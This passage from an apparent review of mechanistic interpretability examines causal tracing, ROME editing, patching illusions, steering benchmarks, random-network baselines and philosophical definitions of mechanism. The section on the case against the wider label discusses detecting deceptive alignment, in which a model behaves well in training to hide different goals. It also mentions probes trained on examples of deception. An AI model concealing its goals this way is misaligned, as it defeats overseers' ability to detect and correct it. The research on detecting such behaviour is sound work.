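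Other researchers at NeurIPS 2025 still used the term more narrowly. The CogInterp workshop's organisers wanted to describe the high-level cognition of AI models, a subject they placed between tests of behaviour and mechanistic interpretability. This placement makes most sense if mechanistic interpretability means the study of a network's low-level parts, much as Zou and colleagues had assumed two years earlier. If the term covers any research on internals, it already includes much of what CogInterp set out to do.

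### Surveys, computer vision and general readers

Surveys from 2024 stayed close to the original definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as an attempt to understand a network by reverse-engineering its internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets a more demanding goal, to "completely specify a neural network's computation".

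Later surveys gave more space to changing models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists better control of AI systems among the uses of the field, along with predicting how models will behave in new situations and which capabilities will appear during training. Steering could still be separate from mechanistic interpretability on this description, since a researcher could first work out a mechanism and then use that knowledge to control the model. The title of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and presents steering as one of three parts of "actionable mechanistic interpretability". The survey appeared in the proceedings of ACL, the conference of the older language research community, a sign that language researchers had taken up the name.

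The 2026 surveys by Naseem and by Sawant and Krejčí also list steering or representation engineering among the field's methods, although both define the field as the study of algorithms. This mismatch may explain much of the confusion, because the definition leads readers to expect an algorithm, but several of the listed methods can succeed without identifying one.

The term has also returned to computer vision, now with its broader meaning. The organisers of a workshop at CVPR (2025) wrote that mechanistic interpretability had transformed the understanding of language models but "remains underutilized in computer vision", the field in which Olah had coined the term. Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a funding proposal, lists questions for the field, including what internal representations encode, what algorithm a network performs and which interventions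 would change its output. Probing can address the first, reverse engineering the second and steering the third, and the proposal counts all three as mechanistic interpretability.

General readers may learn only part of this history. *The Story So Far*, an article in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, introduces the research as an attempt to "reverse engineer" AI and to find the circuits behind problems such as dishonesty. It dates the first big breakthrough to 2023, when researchers found that combinations of neurons could stand for concepts. By then, researchers had published the accounts of curve detectors, induction heads and modular addition. The article describes the goal in the original terms, but the first success it names is a better way to read activations.

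### The case for the wider label

The practical argument is that the methods overlap. A researcher who wants to reverse engineer a network must first inspect its activations, and may then use the same software to train a probe, patch a component or add a vector. The organisers of the 2024 workshop attributed much of the field's growth to shared tutorials and open-source packages such as TransformerLens. Someone who learns to record activations with one of these packages can use that skill for any of the methods.

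Strict boundaries have also proved hard to draw. Nanda's guide put a method and the paper he credited with it on opposite sides of the line, and the 2024 call did the same with similar forms of steering. Saphra and Wiegreffe class sparse autoencoders as a form of probe, so a rule that excluded all probes would exclude one of the field's best-known methods. A rule that admitted only causal evidence would include an experiment that clamps a feature but exclude the work that found the feature.

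A common name might also reduce the neglect language researchers complained about. If mechanistic interpretability includes probing, then Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are part of its history and belong in its tutorials. Under the narrow cultural sense, a newcomer could ignore them as another field's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe want the two communities to connect, and they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular. Arguing over who may use the word would do little to reduce the neglect or connect the communities.

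### The case against it

One drawback of the broader meaning is that people misread older texts. A short LessWrong post meant to help newcomers avoid this, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, had appeared by June 2026. It quotes definitions from the papers on indirect objects and modular addition, both of which refer to reverse engineering, and says that the term now covers any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. For the newer meaning, it cites a post about Google DeepMind's change of direction, which also says that the field has no agreed definition. The LessWrong post presents the change as reasonable, and its only advice is to keep it in mind.

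Its example of a possible misreading is an older claim that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. In the original sense of the term, the claim depends on recovering the model's algorithm. A sufficiently complete account of that algorithm would include a hidden goal even if the goal had not yet affected any answer. In the newer sense, a probe trained on known examples of deception would count, although it might miss kinds of deception absent from those examples. Good results from such probes would therefore not confirm the older claim, and the probes could work even if reverse engineering progressed slowly.

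The post also translates the old "mech interp" as "ambitious mech interp". One commenter uses "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" to mean understanding every step from a model's raw inputs to its final outputs, and would keep plain "mechanistic interpretability" for studying the mechanisms by which a network computes something useful, such as Olah's curve detectors. The account of induction heads fits only the second description, because it covers one step in a longer process. Most of the early results were partial in this way, so although the post's translation is useful, its two-way division has no obvious place for them.

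The commenter mainly objected to using the term for linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, which seemed "perverse". The commenter preferred "interpretability" for reading useful things off weights and activations in general. Another reply confirmed that people do use "mechanistic interpretability" in this broad sense and pointed to the posters from the 2026 workshop. The commenter, who was not a practitioner, accepted that a technical term's clarity matters more than whether its everyday meaning fits. That is a fair standard, but the wider label is not clear while researchers still use the narrow sense too.

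The word "mechanistic" can also make evidence seem stronger than it is. In the toy network, a perfect probe on h2 shows nothing about how the network computes its output. If a paper presents a similar result as mechanistic interpretability, readers may assume that it identifies part of a mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that current research under the name rarely refers to causality, so readers cannot tell from the name whether anyone tested for a cause. Authors can avoid the problem by describing the test they ran.

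The wider meaning also makes it harder to ask whether mechanistic interpretability does better than linear probing or representation engineering. The workshop's organisers could ask this in 2024, and a negative answer would have counted against reverse engineering. Once the name covers all three methods, a success for any of them can look like a success for the field. Researchers can still compare a circuit analysis with a probe on the same task, but they have to name the two methods.

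## What a successful probe, edit or steering vector shows

When one name covers probing, editing, steering and reverse engineering, success with any of them can look like progress in understanding how models work. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers tested how far such success reflects understanding. Some checked whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model seems to store it. Others looked for interventions that succeed for the wrong reason, compared steering with ordinary prompting, or applied interpretability methods to untrained networks.

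### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, keeps facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its activations.
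2. The model reads the same prompt with random noise added to the representation of "Space Needle", and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. The researchers keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. When the researchers held the later MLPs at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

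To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP. If x stands for the activations that enter the matrix, the edited matrix computes

new output = W·x + (b·x)·a

The vector a is the output that would produce the new answer minus the current output. The researchers choose b so that b·x equals 1 for the edited subject and is as small as possible on other text. The edit therefore adds all of a to the output for the Space Needle, and a tenth of a to the output for a subject whose b·x is 0.1.

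Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model assigned a higher probability to the wanted answer than to the alternative. The wanted answer is the false one, except on prompts about similar subjects, where it is the true one because an edit should leave those subjects unchanged.

| Method | The edited fact | The same fact, reworded | Similar subjects |
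|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with limits on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Meng and colleagues edited a model to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, the location that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

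That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for each fact separately. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. On average, edits at layer 6 still achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%.

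If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should succeed most where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This test is limited because nearly every edit succeeded at nearly every layer, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most, though still only slightly, when the task was to make the model answer correctly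 despite noise on the subject's name, a task that closely resembles causal tracing itself.

The best defence of causal tracing is that it finds where information about a fact passes during an ordinary run, whereas editing requires finding where a change can override that information. Hase and colleagues accept this and credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, which is also the best token to edit. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well, which would explain why edits work in so many of them. If that is right, a successful edit at one layer shows only that a fact can be written there. It would support the claim that the model already stored the fact there only if edits at other layers tended to fail.

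### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Patching seems safer than editing, because it inserts only values that the network itself has produced. Makelov and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they measure the activations of both runs along v, call the results p and p′, and compute

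patched activations = h + (p′ − p)·v

In the toy network from the first section, h2 is disconnected from the output and h4 is dormant, so patching either one alone doesn't change the output. The direction (0, 0.894, 0, 0.447) mixes the two. The original hidden values (3, 3, 1, 0) have a projection of 2.68 onto it, and those from the second input, (5, 5, 4, 0), have a projection of 4.47. Patching along this direction adds the difference, 1.79 times the direction, to the original values. This gives (3, 4.6, 1, 0.8) and an output of 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 11.

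Patching h1, which carries x1 to the output, also gives 11, and the two patches agree for every other pair of inputs. In the mixed-direction patch, the difference in h2 sets the size of the change in the output, and h4 produces that change. But replacing h2 and h4 completely with their values from the second input gives (3, 5, 1, 0), and the output stays at 7. A researcher who saw only the outputs of the two patches could wrongly conclude that the network keeps x1 along the mixed direction.

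Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting "Mary" after a sentence in which John's name appears twice. The model's attention heads pass along a signal about which of the two names came first. They looked for this signal with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as expected under a proposed algorithm. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream after that layer.

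The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference has disappeared on average, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

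In the MLP, the ignored part is whatever the output matrix multiplies to zero. That matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect, which leaves room for a direction like the one in the toy network. In the residual stream, the ignored part is whatever doesn't affect where the three name mover heads attend. The MLP direction's effect depended heavily on its ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

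ROME may work in a similar way. Like a patch along one direction, it adds a fixed vector scaled by a measurement of the activations. Makelov and colleagues built an intervention on one direction to imitate each ROME edit. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, the interventions scored below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

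Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". Their main argument uses Makelov's own small network, which has hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + h3

Everyone agrees that h3 carries the input. But raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h3 direction lies partly along a direction that the output ignores. Patching h3 from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives the correct output of 5. Without the ignored part, the patch gives only 1.8. If a direction counts as an illusion whenever its patch depends on an ignored part, h3 would also count as one, even though it is the one direction that everyone regards as genuine.

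Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They interpreted this as a failed search rather than a misleading success. The score in the table can be high even when no answer changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference for that name, but the model still gives it as the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argued that this only trains the direction to produce one particular answer.

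Makelov and colleagues had defended their score in advance, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. They had also tested their directions for the name task on sentences with new names and wording, so the criticism about single pairs does not apply there.

The two groups agree that the MLP in GPT-2 carries almost none of the signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% of the time in the MLP. Their dispute affects which test to trust. Removing the ignored part of a direction can reject a good direction, so that test is weak evidence on its own. Patching the whole component is more convincing, although two parts of the component might both carry the signal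 and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues found that implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

### Comparisons with a prompt and a simple probe

Steering can also look impressive because researchers have not compared it with better methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of detecting concepts and steering towards them in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. It uses 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Another language model wrote examples containing each concept, and methods that needed training received 144 examples per concept, some with it and some without.

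To test steering, the researchers had the model answer ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that answers a question about tax by writing fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge gets zero.

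Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept steered best, followed by further training. Among methods that work on activations, only a new one that learns to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time came close to these two. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than this subtraction at both tasks, even though the concepts came from the labels of their own features.

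Those labels may have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, pointed out that other language models had written them, and used human labels to choose features instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on most posts with a given tag and on few others. They discarded features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of further training that uses relatively little compute, but fell short of prompting.

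This reply succeeds in part, because it shows that an autoencoder can contain a good steering direction that its published labels do not identify. But the researchers chose features partly by a measure that predicts how well they steer, and took their concepts from forum tags instead of the original list, so the comparison with LoRA is not under the same conditions. Jørgensen and Hansen also call prompting a somewhat unfair competitor, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

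That objection hardly matters to a user who wants a certain output. But the success of prompting also shows that a high steering score cannot by itself measure how well anyone understands the model. Prompting controls the output better than methods that use the model's activations, yet it requires no access to them, and nobody would offer a prompt as an account of how the model works.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results for detection in March 2025. The team trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of requests absent from the training data. Linear probes on the ordinary activations did almost perfectly. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on the new kinds, and probes limited to a single feature could not even fit the training data.

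This is strong evidence against using autoencoders for tasks where researchers already have labelled examples, but weaker evidence against using them to find concepts nobody has thought to label, which probes cannot do.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the analysis tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for chance matches.

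*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It reports a simple demonstration using a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for repeated testing, there were several "significant" correlations between the model's activations and positive or negative sentiment, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The correction would remove the weak correlations, but a probe's accuracy can still be well above chance because the random network passes on information about the words in the review.

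A better baseline is therefore the same method applied to many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and n is the number that score at least as well as the real network, the probability of such a result by chance is at most about

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p is 0.0099 with 100 copies and 0.048 with 20. The second value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so 20 copies can be enough for the test.

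The comparison with randomised models covered three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies for each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained model did better than the randomised copies, and the difference was significant in its final layers.

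The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to the information already in the words, so these results do not show that the other layers of BERT lack information about grammar or sentiment. Zhang and Bowman had made the same point with an untrained LSTM in 2018, and control tasks address a related problem. The new contribution is to ask for such a baseline whenever researchers claim to explain a network, including when their method is causal.

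Studies that use sparse autoencoders also need a control with random weights, and Bricken and colleagues included one in 2023. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that found features that looked interpretable in transformers with random weights. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence of something the network learned.

### Several explanations for one network

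Even when a network has learned something, more than one explanation of its behaviour may pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes studies by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy networks exhaustively for explanations. They found many incompatible ones for the same behaviour, and many circuits remained even when they kept only those that were faithful and as small as possible. Statisticians would call the explanation non-identifiable because the evidence fits more than one.

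The paper gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two hidden values, A and B. The output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so it always equals X. Suppose a researcher measures faithfulness in the usual way, by setting everything outside a proposed circuit to zero. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly.

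Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the last of these, the only one that describes the whole network. It also gives no basis for choosing between A and B, because they are interchangeable. More data of the same kind would not help either.

Different interventions do help. The table shows what the network outputs when someone sets one hidden value by hand, and what each circuit predicts.

| Input | Intervention | Network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with both |
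|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both values gives the right answer every time. The completeness test for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 was an early attempt at this kind of comparison.

A researcher who believes that each network follows one true algorithm could reply that the tests are at fault, not the belief. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, in which explanations are models that people build for a purpose, but it argues that someone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out even more than a pragmatist does. When the evidence can't single out one explanation, the paper recommends reporting all that fit. It is not yet clear how often the problem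 matters in large models. Some competing circuits may differ only in which of several equivalent copies they include, as A and B do here. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but it would matter to someone who wanted to disable a behaviour by removing A.

### What interventions can establish

A successful intervention shows that a change at a certain place in the network changes the output, which a probe cannot show. ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts 96.4% of the time, so the edited MLP's output must reach the later steps the model uses to answer differently worded questions about the same subject. This is true whether or not the MLP held the original fact.

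Interventions can also count strongly against a proposed mechanism. Sawant and Krejčí describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the assumptions and try again. The patch of the whole MLP in GPT-2 tested whether that layer carried the signal about the order of the names. If it did, replacing all its activations should have moved the answer towards the other name, but it did not.

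Wu and colleagues used interventions to refine the account of the same circuit. Earlier work had identified two attention heads in layer 8 as responsible for much of the signal. When Wu and colleagues searched for the signal in one head at a time, patching never produced the predicted answer. When they searched in those two heads together, it did so less than 20% of the time. Leaving the two heads out of the full set reduced the success rate most, so the earlier work had found important heads. But the signal was also spread across other heads in the layer.

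If a prediction fails, either the proposed mechanism is wrong or other components are compensating, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. The failure alone therefore doesn't refute the mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues' work on a direction in the residual stream shows how a researcher can go from a successful patch to a claim about what the model uses. They found the direction by training, then calculated, without training on the model's answers, which direction would most affect where the name movers attend. The two directions were very similar (0.78, where 1 is identical and unrelated directions score about 0.03). They also found that the S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had independently identified as the source of the signal, write to the trained direction. Then they examined the trained direction's behaviour on ordinary web text. Together with the patch, this evidence covered where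 the signal comes from, what reads it and what happens when it changes.

### Which claims need which tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists common failures in interpretability research, including claims that don't match what researchers measured. In a typical case, a researcher cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept. The table gives five common claims about a model's internals, with the evidence for each.

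| Claim | Result that supports it | Further test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The information is present" | A probe predicts the property on new examples | The probe does much worse on random labels. To credit the model's training, it must also do worse on randomised copies of the model |
| "This component matters here" | Removing the component, or patching in its value from another input, changes the output | The result holds with other replacement values. If nothing changes, remove possible backups at the same time |
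| "This vector can move behaviour" | Adding the vector changes the output as intended | Random vectors of the same length do not have the same effect, and the output stays fluent and relevant |
| "The model uses this direction" | Patching along the direction changes the output on new examples | Patching the whole component has a similar effect, and other components can be shown to write to the direction and read from it |
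| "This is the algorithm" | A step-by-step description predicts the output, including under interventions that played no part in finding it | Rival descriptions fail on some of those interventions, and the same search finds nothing comparable in randomised networks |

Someone can establish one of these claims without having any evidence for the next, as h2 and h4 in the toy network show.

Causal tracing provides evidence that MLPs in the middle layers matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, and ROME provides evidence that editing one of them can change the answer. Neither shows that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. Steering needs to be compared with prompting only if someone claims that steering is the best way to control a model, because a vector that does worse than a prompt can still be the direction that the model uses.

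The last claim in the table always depends on which rival explanations and which interventions the researchers considered. Four simple interventions were enough to rule out all but one circuit in the network with A and B. Nobody knows in advance which interventions would be enough in a large model, where different pathways may take over in different contexts.

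## Proposed definitions and how they classify the same cases

Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about which results amount to an account of a mechanism. Some ask for a description of parts and how they work together, some ask only for a causal effect, and one engineer would judge every method by its usefulness. Four results from earlier sections show where these standards lead to different answers:

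- the circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify an indirect object
- a linear probe that reads parts of speech from ELMo's activations
- the steering vector that Turner and colleagues made by subtracting activations on "Hate" from those on "Love"
- the sparse autoencoder feature for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer

### Parts organised to produce a phenomenon

In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential account of mechanisms, drawing on biology. In their view, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In the heart, the entities include chambers, valves and muscle, and the activities include contracting, opening and closing. The arrangement and timing of these entities and activities keep blood moving in one direction. Describing the mechanism therefore takes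 more than listing the heart's parts or stating what the heart is for. This approach became known as the new mechanist philosophy.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use this tradition to explain what makes mechanistic interpretability "mechanistic". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same connection.

The toy network from the first section computes y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + h3 + 5·h4, where h1 and h2 are copies of x1, h3 is a copy of x2 and h4 is always zero. The entities in its mechanism are h1, h3 and the output, and the activities are copying, doubling and adding. The indirect object circuit also fits the description, because some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The probe shows only what someone can read from a layer and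 doesn't identify any activity. The "Love" vector changes the output but doesn't identify the parts that normally produce affectionate text. The Arabic feature could be one part of a mechanism, and its one known activity is making Arabic tokens more likely.

Craver later proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the phenomenon, and vice versa. A neuroscientist might disrupt a brain region to see whether a person gets worse at recognising words, then ask the person to recognise words and see whether the region's activity changes. The second experiment helps to exclude background conditions. A calculator's power supply, for example, is not part of how it adds. Cutting the power changes the answer, but entering a different sum does not change how the power supply works.

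Researchers can change the phenomenon in a neural network by changing the input. In the toy network, h1 passes both halves of the test because its value changes with the input and affects the output. The value of h2 changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while h4 can affect the output but never changes with the input. A probe provides evidence only that activations change with the input, and a steering experiment provides evidence only that changing activations affects the output. Steering with the "Love" vector has the same limit, even though the vector comes from two real prompts. The Arabic feature passes both halves because Arabic text activates it and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic.

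Mutual manipulability can still give the wrong answer. The mixed direction from the previous section passes both halves of the test, even though the network uses neither of the direction's parts, h2 and h4. A defender of the test could reply that it applies to single parts, so a researcher should test h2 and h4 separately. That is easy in a network with four hidden values but much harder in a language model, where researchers are still trying to identify the parts.

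Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct division into parts. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single activity when they explain a brain circuit, but explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations describe mechanisms, at different levels. Similarly, someone who wants to control a model's output may need to divide the network differently from someone who wants to detect deception.

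They still require researchers to show that the parts have well-defined causal roles in producing the model's behaviour, so a grouping of neurons doesn't count as a mechanism just because it is convenient. This requirement excludes h2, even if it is useful for reading x1, and makes the Arabic feature a stronger candidate than the probe.

They also distinguish two meanings of "feature". "The Arabic feature" can mean a direction in the activations or the script that the direction stands for, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content. Researchers can disagree about what a direction represents even when they agree on its effects.

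### Causes as what interventions reveal

The philosopher James Woodward sets a different standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, because otherwise something else might have caused the change. Explaining an outcome, on this account, means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different.

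*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition for neural networks, in which a hidden value is a cause of the output if changing it can change the output while everything else that feeds into the output stays fixed. By this definition, h4 is a cause of the toy network's output, even though it is zero on every real input.

Woodward's view links control and explanation more closely than critics of steering do when they say that it controls a model without explaining it. In the earlier example of an invented layer with three activations, the next word became cheerful once the steering strength exceeded two thirds. The output therefore depends on a cause, the steering strength, and this dependence explains why the steered run produced a cheerful word when the unsteered run did not.

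The steering result does not explain why the unsteered model writes cheerfully about a holiday, because that run has no added vector. To explain that, a researcher would have to swap activations at their natural size between ordinary runs. Similarly, h4 in the toy network can explain the effect of adding 1 to it, but not why two inputs give different outputs. Both kinds of explanation are causal, but steering results explain the difference between runs with and without an added vector, while accounts of ordinary behaviour explain differences between ordinary runs.

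Woodward's conditions also limit what the "Love" vector shows. Because the vector contains unintended differences between the two words, its success does not show that it works through the model's representation of love. Woodward also values causal relationships that hold under a wide range of changes. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may work for one model and task but not transfer to another, in which case it explains less.

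The indirect object circuit and the Arabic feature both meet Woodward's standard for a cause, since the output changed when researchers changed them. The probe does not, because training it changes nothing in the network.

One difficulty with this view is that a network contains too many causes. Almost any weight can affect some output, and a list of every effect would not help anyone understand the model. Philosophers of causation reply that a good explanation names a cause at the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues discuss an example by Stephen Yablo, in which someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Explaining a network's output by the exact value of one activation is misleading in the same way if any value in a wide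 range would have had the same effect.

Williams and colleagues note that some philosophers, including Woodward, defend causal explanations that do not describe a mechanism. On this view, a steering result could help explain a model's behaviour without being mechanistic. They add that much of this debate depends on how broadly people define "mechanism".

### A formal test for a simpler description

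Geiger and colleagues start from the fact that a network's weights and arithmetic already give a complete causal description of it, but one that people cannot understand. Their theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simpler algorithm correctly describes the same network. The theory supplies the formal basis missing from the 2020 experiments on BERT, which Atticus Geiger also led.

The theory uses two translations. One, written τ, turns the values inside the network into the values of the algorithm's variables. The other, written ω, turns a change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm. The algorithm is a correct description if, for every change i that has a match,

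τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for the toy network computes D = 2·x1 and then y = D + x2. A researcher claims that h1 encodes D, with D corresponding to 2·h1. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both the network and the algorithm give 7. If the researcher then sets h1 to 5, the network outputs 10 + 1 = 11. The matching change to the algorithm sets D to 10, which also gives 11. The two agree for any other value of h1 and any other input.

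If the researcher had claimed that h2 carries the result of the first step, the claim would fit the unchanged network just as well, because h2 also equals 3. But setting h2 to 5 leaves the network's output at 7, while the algorithm would give 11. The claim therefore fails the test, even though a probe could read the first step's result perfectly from h2.

Geiger and colleagues give a slightly larger example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a network by hand in which two groups of four neurons carry the results for the two pairs. For two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, the answer is false. If a researcher replaces the first group's activations with those from an input whose first pair does not match, the answer changes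 to true, as the algorithm predicts, even though the input still begins with two triangles.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps between inputs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In the toy network, matching D to h1 gives an accuracy of 100%. If x1 is equally likely to take any of ten values, matching D to h2 gives 10%, because the prediction is right only when both inputs have the same x1. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as a search for such approximate abstractions, and presents causal abstraction as a framework that unites intervention-based methods.

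The 2023 theory also covers information spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons store x1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and x2 along (−0.8, 0.6). When x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, their activations are (1, 3), and each activation depends on both x1 and x2. Projecting these activations onto the two directions recovers 3 and 1. To change x1 to 5 without affecting x2, a researcher adds 2 times the first direction, which gives (2.2, 4.6). The researcher can therefore test the directions in the same way as ordinary variables.

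For the indirect object circuit, researchers have applied this test only to the signal about which name came first, and the match was approximate. They cannot apply it to the probe alone, because a probe provides no prediction about what a change would do. The Arabic feature could be one variable in an algorithm that no one has written down yet. Geiger and colleagues say their theory can describe activation steering, but for the "Love" vector, the account to be tested has only one step, from the added vector to the changed text.

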